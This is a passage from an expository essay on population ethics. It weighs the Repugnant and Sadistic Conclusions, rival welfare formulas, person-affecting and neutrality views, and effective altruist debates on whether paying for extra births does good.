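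Huemer defends each premise. Everyone who exists in either world has a selfish reason to prefer A+ to A, since the original people gain a point and the others would rather live at 0.1 than not live. Even people who don't count the interests of merely possible people should agree, because the 10 billion who exist in both worlds are better off. Almost nobody thinks equality is bad in itself. And someone whose preferences aren't transitive can lose money by following them. A person who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea would pay a little each time to swap tea for juice, juice for coffee and coffee for tea, and end up with the original drink and less money.

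A few philosophers, including Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels, nonetheless reject transitivity. Parfit instead resisted the second step, arguing that a change is for the worse if it loses one of the best things in life, even if people gain a great deal overall. He imagined the people of Z living on muzak and potatoes, with no Mozart. Huemer replies that Haydn is only slightly worse than Mozart, other composers are only slightly worse than Haydn, and so on, so it is hard to see where a loss could become too great for any number of benefits to outweigh.

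Tännsjö adds that people in Z might have the best things too, and could be at 1 because they have to struggle so hard for them. The last section's point about ideas supports this, since a recording of Mozart is also non-rival, and a trillion people can enjoy it as easily as 10 billion can.

### Accepting the conclusion

Huemer and Tännsjö accept that Z is better. They trust the premises more than the feeling that the conclusion must be false, and they offer several explanations of that feeling.

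We may be asking which world we would rather live in. That question favours A, but it assumes that we would exist in A. Z has 100 times as many people, so someone who was certain to live in Z might have only a 1% chance of living in A. A 1% chance of a life at 80 has an expected value of 0.8, which is less than a guaranteed life in Z at 1.

We are also bad at imagining large numbers and at adding up small ones. Huemer's example is a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick. If you could fold it in half 50 times, it would be about 18 million miles thick, though most people guess less than a hundred feet. We may similarly fail to see how much good a trillion slightly good lives contain.

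This can't be the whole explanation. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (Sakamoto 2022) compares ten people at a decent welfare level of 10 with 101 people at a level of 1, who are barely surviving in poverty. The total view ranks the larger group higher because its welfare adds up to 101 rather than 100. Many people will find this ranking just as hard to accept, even though 101 people are easy to imagine.

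The last explanation is that we picture the lives in Z as worse than they are. Huemer points out that it is hard to tell a very slightly good life from a neutral or slightly bad one. Tännsjö suspects that many ordinary lives, with their anxiety and bereavement, may score about 1. Suppose A contains 10 billion blue whales that are never hungry or worried and Z contains billions upon billions of people like us. Then A is no longer obviously better. But Cowie argues in *Does the repugnant conclusion have any probative force?* that nobody has a clear enough idea of a minimally good life to make such claims. If so, the judgement that Z is repugnant is poorly supported, and so is Tännsjö's suggestion that the lives in Z might be much like ours.

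Tännsjö doesn't expect anyone to sense directly that Z is better. Explaining away the intuition against Z removes an objection at most, so the positive case still depends on the three premises.

### Three rival formulas

Most theories designed to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion reject mere addition, because their formulas imply that adding a good life can make the world worse. The table compares these theories for a world of 10 billion people at welfare level 80, using a critical level of 10 and one possible version of the variable-value theory.

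| Theory | Value of a population | An extra life is an improvement if it is above |
|---|---|---|
| Total | *n* × *w̄* | 0 |
| Critical-level | *n* × (*w̄* − 10) | 10 |
| Variable-value | *w̄* × *g*(*n*) | 40 |
| Average | *w̄* | 80 |

The theories also differ on how much existing people may lose to make room for others. On the total view, a 1% increase in population is still an improvement if average welfare falls by up to about 0.8 points. The limit is 0.7 points on the critical-level theory and 0.4 on this variable-value theory. On the average view, average welfare can't fall at all.

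On the average view, a world with an average welfare of 80 is always better than one with an average of 1, so the Repugnant Conclusion doesn't arise in this form. But a birth today improves the world only if the child turns out happier than average, or makes others enough happier to compensate. Perhaps half of all births would fail that test, including many that everyone involved is glad about.

The average view also leads to what the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius called the Sadistic Conclusion, that creating unhappy people can be better than creating happy ones. Sakamoto's example starts with ten people at welfare level 10. Adding 100 people at 1 lowers the average to 1.8, while adding one person at −1 lowers it only to 9. So the average view ranks creating one person with a bad life above creating 100 people with good lives. It also implies that if everyone were in agony at −100, adding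 more people at −50 would improve the world.

**Critical-level theories.** These subtract a fixed amount, *c*, from each person's wellbeing before adding up:

*V* = (*w*₁ − *c*) + (*w*₂ − *c*) + … + (*w*ₙ − *c*)

If the critical level *c* is 10, world A is worth 700 billion and world Z is worth minus 9 trillion. A birth today improves the world if the child's expected lifetime welfare is above 10, so a low critical level supports population growth almost as strongly as the total view does.

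The difficulty is that lives between 0 and 10 are good for the people living them but lower the world's total value. A million people in torment at −100 contribute −110 million, while thirteen million people at 1 contribute −117 million, which is worse. Huemer calls this the Strong Sadistic Conclusion and finds it much harder to accept than the Repugnant one. The Repugnant Conclusion also still follows just above the critical level, since 701 billion people at 11 are worth more than 10 billion at 80. Raising *c* makes that comparison easier to accept, because the larger population is then better off, but it also means that more good lives lower the total.

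**Variable-value theories.** The philosopher Thomas Hurka and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng described these as a compromise, though Ng prefers the total view. Extra lives add value, but less and less of it as the population grows. The function *g*(*n*) rises with population and never passes a ceiling. The version in the table is:

*g*(*n*) = 10 billion × *n* / (*n* + 10 billion)

World A is then worth 80 × 5 billion, or 400 billion. No population at wellbeing 1, however large, can be worth more than 10 billion. Doubling A to 20 billion people at the same wellbeing raises its value by a third, whereas the total view would double it. The case for an extra birth therefore gets weaker as the population grows.

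In large populations these theories behave like the average view and have the same problems. Adding 100 billion people at welfare level 1 to world A would reduce its value from 400 billion to 75 billion, while adding a billion people at −1 would reduce it only to about 380 billion. The value of a birth today also depends on people who lived long ago. If we discovered that ancient Egypt had been much more populous or much happier than we thought, we would have to revise how good it is to have a child now. This seems absurd, as Parfit thought.

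### Why every theory has an unwelcome result

In 1989 Ng proved that any plausible theory must accept the Repugnant Conclusion or reject either mere addition or non-anti-egalitarianism. This leaves a way out for the rival formulas above, which reject mere addition. Arrhenius published a theorem in 2000 that does not assume it. The theorem covers theories that rank populations by wellbeing alone, and it uses three weaker conditions:

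- If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
- If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than everyone else, it is at least as bad to add more people who are even worse off.
- Adding some large number of very happy people and one slightly unhappy person is at least as good as adding the same number of people whose lives are all barely worth living.

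Arrhenius proved that any theory meeting all three has at least one of three bad implications. It leads to the Repugnant Conclusion or the Sadistic Conclusion, or it sometimes ranks a perfectly equal population below an unequal one of the same size with lower average wellbeing.

If adding one barely good life makes the world slightly worse, adding enough of them will normally make it worse than adding one slightly bad life would. Rejecting mere addition to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion therefore tends to lead to the Sadistic Conclusion.

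Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2020) write in *Does climate change policy depend importantly on population ethics?* that this and later theorems show that every possible approach has at least one seemingly counterintuitive implication. At least one of our considered moral beliefs therefore appears to be false. A critic who rejects the intrinsic case because of the Repugnant Conclusion must also show that some other theory's worst implication is easier to accept.

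In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, published in *Utilitas*, 29 philosophers, economists and demographers agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, and that researchers should stop making it their central goal to avoid that conclusion (Zuber, Venkatesh et al., 2021). The signatories include MacAskill and two people then at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruist causes. The group doesn't endorse the total view or any population policy, and its members have different reasons for agreeing. Some think the conclusion is true, while others doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear enough meaning. Some argue that a population as large as Z may never be possible, so the total view may never have repugnant implications in practice.

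They also quote one of Parfit's last papers, in which he called it a mistake to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions seem implausible. He still hoped to find a way to avoid this conclusion.

When Spears (2021) announced the statement on the EA Forum, some readers objected that it offered little new argument and relied on the authority of its signatories. Spears replied that it takes a substantive position and that joint statements are common in interdisciplinary fields. Plant worries that readers of MacAskill's book, which mentions the statement, will think philosophers have reluctantly agreed on the total view, when many still reject it. The 29 signatories weren't a representative sample of the field, so their agreement is weak evidence of what most philosophers think. Their main claim is still hard to resist after Arrhenius's theorem, because if every theory has some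 bad implication, having one can't be enough to rule a theory out.

### A theory that avoids both conclusions

Sakamoto's theory avoids both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusions while keeping several standard conditions. One is that making one person better off and nobody worse off is always an improvement. In its simplest form, the theory gives each population a score with two parts. The first rises with total wellbeing but never exceeds a ceiling. The second is the geometric mean of everyone's wellbeing, found by multiplying all *n* levels together and taking the *n*th root. If anyone is at zero or below, the second part is zero.

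Suppose the ceiling is 100 and both A and Z are large enough to come very close to it. A scores about 100 + 80 = 180 and Z about 100 + 1 = 101, which avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. Adding happy people also always scores higher than adding unhappy people, because an unhappy person lowers the first part of the score and reduces the second to zero.

But adding one person to A whose life is exactly neutral reduces the geometric mean to zero. A's score drops from 180 to 100, and A ranks below Z. Adding a person at 0.001 instead would make almost no difference. No gain to the other 10 billion people can make up for the neutral life, because the first part of the score can't go above 100. The theory breaks Arrhenius's third condition, since one slightly unhappy person can outweigh any number of very happy ones.

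Sakamoto doesn't consider this an acceptable solution either. A further theorem in the paper shows that the problem isn't limited to this formula. If large enough gains to everyone else can ever make up for adding a person at zero welfare, any theory that meets a few other standard conditions implies at least one of the two conclusions.

The theory also has a practical problem. At least one person in history has surely had a life at or below zero, so if we count past people, the second part of the score is zero whatever we do. The simplest version of the theory then ranks our options exactly as the total view would.

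### Counting everyone who exists anyway

A donor's decision does not affect the wellbeing of people who have died, distant strangers or most wild animals. Their wellbeing adds the same amount to the total under every option, so it makes no difference to how the total view ranks the options. It can make a large difference to how the average view ranks them.

*Repugnant conclusions* (Spears and Budolfson, 2021) gives an example in which ten people with a welfare of −10 exist whatever we do. We can add either ten people at 9 or 10,000 people at a millionth of a point. Average welfare would be −0.5 with the first option and about −0.01 with the second. So the average view favours adding the 10,000 lives barely worth living, while the total view favours adding the ten very good ones.

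Spears and Budolfson prove that every theory meeting a few weak conditions implies choices like this in some circumstances, even when the larger group also includes additional lives of suffering. Their proof covers the total, average and variable-value views. It doesn't cover critical-level theories, but a second proof does, in which some of the tiny benefits can go to people who already exist. Spears and Budolfson conclude that the Repugnant Conclusion can't help us choose between theories.

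A defender of the average view could answer that the 10,000 lives in the example dilute existing misery, and that this seems different from outnumbering happy people in an otherwise empty world. Spears and Budolfson think people who exist either way don't affect how repugnant a choice is, but on the average view they affect every comparison. Still, every real choice is made in a world with a past, so someone who adopts the average view to avoid repugnant choices can't rely on the empty-world case.

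Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, work out what happens when the unaffected population is very large. Suppose it has *N* members with an average wellbeing of *c*, and we add *m* people. The average then changes by:

[(*w*₁ − *c*) + … + (*w*ₘ − *c*)] / (*N* + *m*)

The numerator is the critical-level formula. If *N* is far larger than any number of people we might add, the denominator is almost the same for every option, so the average view ranks the options as a critical-level theory would. Tarsney and Thomas prove that variable-value theories converge to the same ranking.

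The unaffected population may well be large enough. About 100 billion humans have ever lived, but Tarsney and Thomas also count animals. If 100 billion mammals have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out, with a tenth of them replaced each year, about 660 quadrillion have lived. Counting all vertebrates over 500 million years gives about 500 quintillion. Most of these animals had short lives, so Tarsney and Thomas think their average wellbeing was probably very close to zero, and perhaps slightly negative. The critical level would then also be close to zero, which would make the average view almost the same as the total view.

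If the background population is 660 quadrillion mammals with zero welfare, adding the people of world A would raise average welfare by about 1.2 millionths of a point, while adding the people of world Z would raise it by about 1.5 millionths. The average view would then rank Z above A, just as the total view does.

One could leave out the animals. In that case *c* is roughly the average wellbeing of past humans, and if life has improved over the centuries, most births today would count as improvements. Or one could ignore everyone our choices can't affect, but Tarsney and Thomas show that this leads to odd behaviour. In their example, one person who follows the average view in this way chooses first and a second one chooses later:

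- The first creates either one person at 0, who will be dead by the time of the second choice, or one person at −1, who will live after it.
- The second creates either three people at 5 or one person at 6.

If the first person creates the neutral life, the second ignores it and chooses the one person at 6, for an overall average of 3. If the first creates the unhappy life, the second has to count it and chooses the three people at 5, for an average of 3.5. So the first person creates someone unhappy just to influence the second's choice. Both would have preferred the neutral life followed by the three people at 5, for an average of 3.75.

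Tarsney and Thomas admit that any estimate of the background average is very speculative. If advanced alien civilisations make up most of the universe's population, the average could be very high or very low. But on their less exotic guess, a donor who holds the average view and counts wild animals should value a happy child's birth almost as a follower of the total view would, and consider a million such births about a million times as good as one.

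## Views on which adding happy people is no benefit

The theories in the last section differ on how much an extra happy life is worth, but under all of them at least some such lives are an improvement. Many people think adding a happy person is never an improvement in itself. In 1973 the philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." If this view is right, a donor who pays for nine extra births in Flint has done no good by that alone, however happy the children turn out to be.

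Broome's *Should We Value Population?* (2005) shows how much we rely, without noticing, on the idea that adding happy people is no benefit. When a government makes a road safer, the people it saves go on to have children, who have children of their own. The combined wellbeing of these descendants is usually much greater than that of the people saved, but economists leave it out when they value road safety. Scarce resources can't explain the omission, because existing people use resources too. If that made new people a net burden, existing people would be one as well, and we would have no reason to spend so much on keeping them alive.

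### Neutrality, person-affecting views and the asymmetry

Neutrality about adding people concerns only the value of the new life itself, so the new person's effects on others can still be good or bad. Most people who hold this view make an exception for miserable lives, and some also make one for extremely good lives.

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better only if it is better *for* someone. This is one reason to accept neutrality. If a couple decide not to have a child, that decision is not worse for anyone.

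The procreation asymmetry is the view that we have reason not to create miserable people but no matching reason to create happy ones. Frick (2014), in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, distinguishes this claim about reasons from a similar claim about value, that a miserable life makes the world worse but a happy one doesn't make it better. He defends both and thinks the first explains the second.

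Anyone who accepts the asymmetry has to answer two objections. We have reason to benefit existing people, for example by saving their lives, so why not benefit possible people by creating them? And if the misery in a future life is a reason against creating it, why isn't the happiness in a future life a reason in favour?

The philosopher Jeff McMahan points out that a life can be good for the person living it if the good in it outweighs the bad, which involves no comparison with not existing. So a defender of the asymmetry can't answer the first objection just by saying that existence benefits no one because there is no earlier state to compare it with. They still have to explain why the kind of benefit McMahan describes gives us no reason to act.

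### The non-identity problem

Suppose a woman wants a child and can conceive now or in a few months. If she conceives now, she will have a child, X, with a wellbeing of 50. If she waits, she will have a different child, Y, with a wellbeing of 80. Waiting would not make her worse off. Almost everyone thinks she should wait.

Person-affecting views have difficulty explaining why a woman should wait to conceive if she could have one child, X, now or a different and happier child, Y, later. Having X now isn't worse for X, who would otherwise never exist and whose life is well worth living. It isn't worse for Y either, because Y never exists. Since it is worse for nobody, these views give her no reason to wait. Parfit named this the non-identity problem. It doesn't arise if she is already pregnant and a simple treatment would raise the same child's wellbeing from 50 to 80, because refusing the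 treatment would be worse for that child.

The problem affects large policies too. Pummer's *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* describes a carbon policy that is slightly worse for the 8 billion people alive now but gives the trillions who live two centuries or more from now much higher welfare. The policy also changes when people conceive, so those trillions are different people from those who would otherwise have lived. On a strict person-affecting view, the policy is therefore slightly worse for people alive now and benefits no one.

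Frick examines three attempts to do better by limiting whose wellbeing counts. The table compares them with the total view.

| View | Whose wellbeing gives us reasons | Reason not to create a miserable child? | Reason to create a happy child? | Reason to have Y and not X? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | Everyone who could exist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Presentism | People alive now | No | No | No |
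| Actualism | People who ever actually live | Yes | No | No |
| Asymmetrical necessitarianism | People who will exist whatever we do, plus anyone whose life is bad | Yes | No | No |

Someone with the usual intuitions would answer yes, no and yes, but no row in the table has that combination. Presentism even implies that we have no reason, for the child's own sake, to avoid creating a child who would live in agony.

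Another difficulty for actualism is that it can imply that whichever choice we make, we should have made the other. Suppose we have to create either J, who will live in agony for 25 years, or K, who will live in agony for 50. Creating J seems the lesser evil. But if we create J, then J's suffering counts and K's doesn't, so we should have created K. If we create K, only K's suffering counts, so we should have created J.

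### Reasons that depend on someone existing

Frick thinks these views fail because they change whose wellbeing counts instead of how it counts. On the total view, wellbeing is something to produce, so creating a happy person and making an existing person happier are two ways of producing more of it. Frick thinks instead that people's wellbeing matters because people matter, so we have a reason to make someone happy only if that person exists at some time.

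His main analogy is with promises. Knowing that you can't keep a promise is a reason not to make it, but being able to keep one is no reason to make it. Similarly, we ought to treat each other justly, but we have no reason to create more people so that they can treat each other justly too. The pattern also appears outside morality. A climber without a working oxygen mask has a reason to stay off Mount Everest, but owning a mask is not a reason to climb it.

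The corresponding rule for having children is conditional: *if you create a person, make sure that person's life is worth living*. You can follow it by having a child whose life goes well or by having no child. If any child you had would have an incurable and agonising disease, you can follow the rule only by not having one, which gives the first half of the asymmetry. If your child would be happy, you follow the rule whether or not you have the child, which gives the second half.

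Your reason must be to make the whole conditional true. If the reason arose only once you had created the child, it would come too late to count against creating a miserable one.

Frick adds a second rule for the woman choosing between X and Y: if you are going to create someone, you have reason to create the person whose life will go better. He again compares this with promises. If you are going to make one of two promises, and could keep one fully but the other only in part, you should make the one you can keep fully. The woman therefore has a reason to have Y instead of X, but no reason to have Y instead of no child. This gives the answers yes, no and yes.

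Frick later published the argument as *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020). *Against Conditional Beneficence*, a post on the EA Forum, says it is widely regarded as the best defence of the asymmetry but argues that it rests on three conceptual errors. One is that Frick seems to conflate two distinctions when he contrasts reasons to bring about good states of affairs with reasons to care about particular people. In *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry* (2025), Bykvist and Campbell consider the account more plausible than earlier ones but also have reservations.

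Frick doesn't claim to refute the total view, and the analogy with promises wouldn't be enough to do so. Keeping a promise gives someone what you already owed them, so it is easy to believe that a world with more kept promises is no better for it. But a happy life contains friendships, pleasures and achievements that seem valuable whether or not anyone owed them to the person. Someone who thinks more good is better can therefore agree with Frick about promises and oxygen masks and still deny that happiness is like them. Frick does answer what had been the most serious charge against the asymmetry, by showing that a person can accept it without giving the wrong answer about X and Y.

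### Broome's objection

Broome finds neutrality attractive but argues that no consistent account of which worlds are better can include it. The numbers here follow examples in Rabinowicz (2009), *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, a reply that defends neutrality.

| World | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | never exists |
| B | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 |

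Suppose that "neutral" means the world with Cain is exactly as good as A, the world without him. Then B and C are each as good as A, so they must be equally good. But C is better for Cain than B and the same for everyone else, so C is better. Adding Cain could therefore leave the world exactly as good as before at no more than one level of wellbeing.

The obvious repair is to say that A and B can't be ranked, so neither is better and they aren't equally good. Philosophers call such options incomparable or incommensurate. The standard example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between caring for his mother in France and joining the Free French forces in Britain. If A can't be ranked against either B or C, C can be better than B without contradiction.

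D is better than B, since Cain gains 2 points while Eve loses only 1, and everyone ends up equal. B is not worse than A, so D can't be worse than A either, because if it were, B would be worse than A too. But going from A to D involves a loss for Eve and the addition of a supposedly neutral life. A loss combined with something neutral should make D worse than A, and it doesn't. Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy, because an added life can cancel out a harm to someone else.

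The harm can be much larger when more people are added. Suppose Adam starts at 30 and Eve at 40. We could add 100 people at a wellbeing of 1, for a total of 170. Or we could add the same 100 people at 3 and reduce Adam and Eve to 3 as well, for a total of 306. If the second option is better than the first, it is not worse than the original world, even though Adam and Eve have lost at least nine-tenths of their wellbeing. Rabinowicz notes that this case is less convincing than the small one, because some people will deny that gains of 2 points each for 100 people can make up for such large individual losses.

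Broome's real-world example is global warming, which he expected in 2005 to kill hundreds of thousands of people a year for longer than anyone could foresee. It will also change how many people are ever born, because those it kills would have had descendants and because huge migrations affect birth rates. If these changes in population are neutral in the greedy sense, they may cancel the badness of the deaths, and we would have to conclude that global warming is probably not bad. The same would apply to tax reforms and most other large policies. Broome considers this absurd and concludes that there can be at most one neutral level of wellbeing, which leads to a version of the critical-level view.

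Greedy neutrality can cancel gains as well. In 2022 the philosopher Kieran Setiya used neutrality to argue against MacAskill's case for preventing extinction, since on this view the trillions of lives that would follow don't make the world better. *Neutrality about creating good lives* (Steele 2022) replies that neutrality implies more than Setiya wants. Steele compares human extinction with world peace followed by a long and happy future. Peace would be a huge gain for people alive today. In a third outcome, the future is just as long and has the same population, but today's people gain nothing and later generations are happier still. If neutrality has no upper limit and we compare equal populations by their total wellbeing, this third outcome is better than peace but can't be ranked against extinction. So peace isn't better than extinction either. Steele finds this more disturbing than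 the implication that adding happy people can cancel harms.

### Two ways to keep neutrality

Rabinowicz accepts greediness and denies that it is a problem. He argues that Broome uses "neutral" in two senses. In the first, a neutral thing makes no difference to the value of the world, so it shouldn't be able to cancel anything. But neutrality about adding people means only that an added life, on its own, makes the world neither better nor worse. Adding Cain does make a difference, because the resulting world can't be ranked against the original, so we have no reason to expect that Eve's loss will still make the outcome worse once he exists.

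Rabinowicz also traces the incomparability to what "better" means. He takes one thing to be better than another if everyone ought to prefer it. Two things are incomparable when people may reasonably prefer either, and this could be true of a world with one more contented person and the same world without them.

Broome's own theory has a similar problem, because he thinks it is indeterminate where the neutral level lies. In the example, Adam and Eve start at 30 and 40, then drop to 3 and are joined by 100 people at 3. If the neutral level is 1, the original world is worth 68 and the crowded one 204. If it is 3, they are worth 64 and 0. When both levels are acceptable, Broome also can't say which world is better.

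Rabinowicz's position is consistent, but it gives up much of what made neutrality useful. People wanted to ignore how road safety, taxes and climate policy affect population, but on his version those effects can determine whether a policy is better at all. For example, a government that made its citizens poorer to raise the birth rate would not have made the world better, but it would not always have made it worse either.

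The other response is to let the ranking of two worlds depend on which other options are available. This breaks a rule called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under that rule, a diner who prefers apple pie to cherry shouldn't switch to cherry after learning that the kitchen also has blueberry. Frick rejects a version of the rule and uses this to answer the argument from mere addition described in the last section.

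In the example of Adam, Eve and Cain, the argument against neutrality relies on D being better than B and B being not worse than A. On an option-dependent theory, creating Cain at 1 may be acceptable if the only alternative is not creating him. But when D is also available, creating him at 1 means passing up the chance to give him 3. This makes B unacceptable, so we can't use it to link A and D. We can compare A with D directly and prefer A, because D makes Eve worse off for the sake of someone who didn't have to exist.

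This is less strange than the diner's behaviour. If you promise to meet a friend at the station, arriving five minutes late is acceptable if that is the best you can do, but less so if you could just as easily have been on time. What we owe people often depends on what we could have done for them. It is harder to believe that the *value* of a world depends on which other options were available, since nothing in the world itself has changed. Option-dependence therefore suits the asymmetry better as a claim about our reasons than as a claim about which worlds are better. Broome also allows that some of the intuition may survive as a claim about what we are responsible for.

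### The dispute within effective altruism

Plant's objection to MacAskill, that most far-future people are hypothetical, draws on person-affecting reasoning. Plant asks whether we can harm or benefit people who don't exist, and compares them to James Bond, whom we can't harm. Plant also argues that because our actions change who is born, we can't make the lives of far-future people go better and can only replace some of them with others.

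Defenders of longtermism answer that the same reasoning would excuse acts that are obviously wrong, such as a government burying millions of landmines set to go off in 200 years. The project would change who is born in the meantime, so the people it eventually maims might never have existed without it, and their lives may still be worth living. The non-identity problem is usually taken to show that something is wrong with the person-affecting view, not that we cannot make the far future better.

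They also point out that neutrality undermines only part of longtermism. Someone who doesn't care how many people live in 2300 can still care whether they live well, and so has reason to prevent a permanent dictatorship or a ruined climate. MacAskill's book says much the same. This is a good defence of longtermism in general, but Plant is right that neutrality greatly weakens the case for preventing extinction, which is one of the movement's main concerns. It weakens even further the case for raising birth rates, which depends more directly on the idea that adding people is good.

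In *Debating myself on whether "extra lives lived" are as good as "deaths prevented"*, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky writes a dialogue between a utilitarian version of himself and a non-utilitarian one. The utilitarian starts with a quintillion (10¹⁸) possible future people and a 1% chance that humanity lasts long enough for them all to live, which gives an expected 10¹⁶ people. Reducing the risk of extinction by one part in 100 million would then be worth 100 million lives, while a very successful donor might prevent 10,000 early deaths today.

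The donor's choice depends on whether those future people count as beneficiaries. If only the 8 billion people alive now count, the same reduction in risk saves an expected 80 lives, even if extinction would happen in their lifetimes, so the donor should prevent the 10,000 deaths instead.

The non-utilitarian Karnofsky does take this view, but has difficulty with the asymmetry between happy and miserable lives. Every new life has some chance of being miserable. If misery counts against creating a life and happiness doesn't count in favour, a birth can make things worse but never better. The same reasoning applies to civilisation. Suppose humanity has a 99% chance of a flourishing future and a 1% chance of an equally large dystopia. Someone who counts only the dystopia should hope for extinction. To avoid this conclusion, one has to say that the good future is at least about 1% as good as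 the dystopia is bad, and with a quintillion people, 1% is still an enormous amount of value.

A defender of the asymmetry can say that the good in a life makes up for the bad in that same life, so some pain in an ordinary life gives us no reason to prevent that life. This doesn't help when a child's life is bad overall, because somebody else's happiness would have to make up for it. Frick denies that the asymmetry commits us to opposing procreation. Nebel's *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence* also tries to avoid that conclusion while defending the claim that a miserable life is worse for a person than not existing but a happy life isn't better. The apparent conflict with procreation remains the most awkward problem for the asymmetry, since almost everyone who finds it attractive also thinks it is fine to have children.

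By the end of the dialogue, the non-utilitarian has no good reply but feels tricked into agreeing, and would rather prevent deaths and improve education than follow a theory to such a strange conclusion. Even the utilitarian doesn't recommend having as many children as possible, partly because it is unclear how births now affect the population in the very long run. Karnofsky sympathises with both speakers. If he had $1 billion to give away, these arguments would lead him to spend a substantial part of it, but probably not most, on reducing existential risk.

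### Views that put suffering first

Some effective altruists go further than neutrality and hold suffering-focused views, which give reducing suffering priority over creating happiness. On the strictest of these views, no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. MacAskill rejects any such asymmetry, arguing that whatever makes it bad to create a life of suffering should also make it good to create a flourishing one. Suffering-focused critics reply that suffering is a problem for the person who has it, but the absence of happiness is not a problem if nobody exists to miss it. Some add that happiness is only freedom from craving and distress, which an unborn person doesn't need.

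Their strongest objection to the total view is the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Karnofsky presents it as a choice between two worlds. The first has a quintillion flourishing people. The second has a quintillion people in terrible suffering, plus a larger number whose lives are just about worth living. If each flourishing person has a welfare of 80, each suffering person −100 and each of the rest 1, the total view ranks the second world higher once it contains more than 180 quintillion people whose lives are just about worth living.

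This conclusion is harder to accept than the Repugnant Conclusion, in which nobody has a bad life. Our reluctance to accept it also can't depend on our imagining slightly good lives as worse than they are, since a quintillion people really are in agony. Karnofsky's utilitarian accepts it, arguing that every theory of population has some unwelcome result and that we are bad at imagining such large numbers. Suffering-focused critics consider it the more relevant test for longtermism, because any vast future civilisation would probably include a vast number of very bad lives along with the good ones.

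They make the same complaint about proposals to increase today's population. If about 280 million people now live with depression, twice as many people at the same rate would mean 560 million. About 700,000 deaths by suicide a year would become 1.4 million. Twice as many people would live in war zones, or endure torture in prison camps. The critics suspect that people who ask for more humans are picturing healthy and prosperous ones. (Many are also worried about the animals that a larger population would eat.)

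One reply is that a larger population also has more people working to end these problems. Suppose a disease affects 1% of people and today's population would need 50 years of research to find a cure. With 8 billion people, 80 million are ill for 50 years, or 4 billion years of illness. With 16 billion people doing twice as much research, 160 million are ill for 25 years, which is also 4 billion years, and the cure arrives 25 years earlier. If researchers sometimes duplicate each other's work, the wait falls by less than half and the larger population has more illness in total.

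So for a curable disease, progress can roughly cancel the extra suffering that population growth brings, but it produces a net reduction only if growth also improves how research works or how well societies use it. The reply is weaker for war and torture, because laboratory research is unlikely to find a cure for them. The rates of such harms can still fall. Fewer young children die each year now than in 1990, although the world's population has grown by about half, but this doesn't show that population growth caused the decline.

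The objection is still weaker than it seems, because doubling the population at the same rates also doubles the number of people who are glad to be alive, and on the total view their happiness can outweigh the misery. Rejecting this requires giving suffering much more weight than happiness, or holding that happiness can't outweigh suffering at all. The stricter view is hard to accept because it implies that a painless end to all life would leave things better than they are now. Milder versions avoid this by letting enough happiness compensate for suffering, but they then also allow that some population growth is good.

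### What extra people do for those who exist anyway

These views remove most or all of the intrinsic case for births, but not the instrumental case. A child born this year might help to find a treatment for dementia 40 years from now, when someone who is 30 today will be 70 and may need it. That is a benefit even on a strict person-affecting view. But such benefits would have to justify the whole cost of extra births. To match bed nets at the Flint price, each extra child would have to do as much good for others as saving about 20 lives.

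It also matters which other people count. A discovery can help people for centuries, but a policy that changes the number of births soon changes who is born. Most of the later beneficiaries would then exist only because of the policy, and a strict person-affecting view ignores their gains, as it does with Pummer's carbon policy. Frick's second rule, which favours creating people who will be better off, suggests a way to count those gains.

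On Rabinowicz's version of neutrality, even gains to existing people may not be enough to make adding a person an improvement. Suppose Adam's wellbeing is 3 and Eve's is 1. Cain is born at 1 and discovers something that raises Eve to 2, for a total of 6. If Cain had instead been born at 3 and Eve had stayed at 1, the total would have been 7. That outcome would have been better than the one with the discovery, but still not better than the world without Cain. So the outcome with the discovery can't be better than the world without Cain either, and greedy neutrality has cancelled Eve's gain. The instrumental case for adding people is safer with a view like Frick's about our reasons, on which Eve's gain is a reason to want the discovery and Cain's own happiness is no reason for or against his birth.

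## The view that more people is good but not the best use of resources

Many effective altruists accept the total view and agree that one more happy child makes the world better, but still think that paying for births is a poor use of money. They reject only premise 5, that extra births do more good than the alternatives.

For the sake of argument, defenders of this view grant that effects on the far future matter most, that only wellbeing has value, and that an extra good life always adds value, though many of them are unsure about these assumptions. They then consider whether extra births would increase the long-run population, speed up economic growth, and help humanity survive a catastrophe. They conclude that more births would be good on balance, but that the benefits are orders of magnitude smaller than those of effective altruism's top causes.

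### A permanent rise or a head start

Let *p* be the chance that humanity survives the dangers of the next few centuries, *N* the number of people who will live afterwards if it does, and *w* their average wellbeing. The expected wellbeing of those later generations is:

*p* × *N* × *w*

Raising either *N* or *p* by 1% raises the product by 1%. For *p*, that could mean a rise from 50% to 50.5%. Making every later generation 1% larger would therefore be as valuable as raising humanity's chance of survival by the same proportion, which would be a remarkable achievement for any donor.

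A temporary rise in population is worth far less than a permanent one. Suppose population grows by 1% a year until it reaches the most that available resources can support, then stays there for a billion years. An extra 82 million people today, about 1% of the world's population, would mean reaching that limit one year sooner, and the extra year at the limit would add only a billionth to the whole. If the same 82 million people made every later generation 1% larger, the gain would be ten million times as great.

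At Flint's price of $107,000 per birth, those people would cost about $8.8 trillion. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, cite estimates by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that the expected number of future lives is 10²⁴ and that $100 of protection against pandemics saves an expected 200 million of them. On those estimates, increasing the expected number of future lives by a billionth through pandemic protection costs about $500 million. Extra births cost about 18,000 times as much for the same benefit if they only give humanity a head start, but about 1/570 as much if they raise the population permanently.

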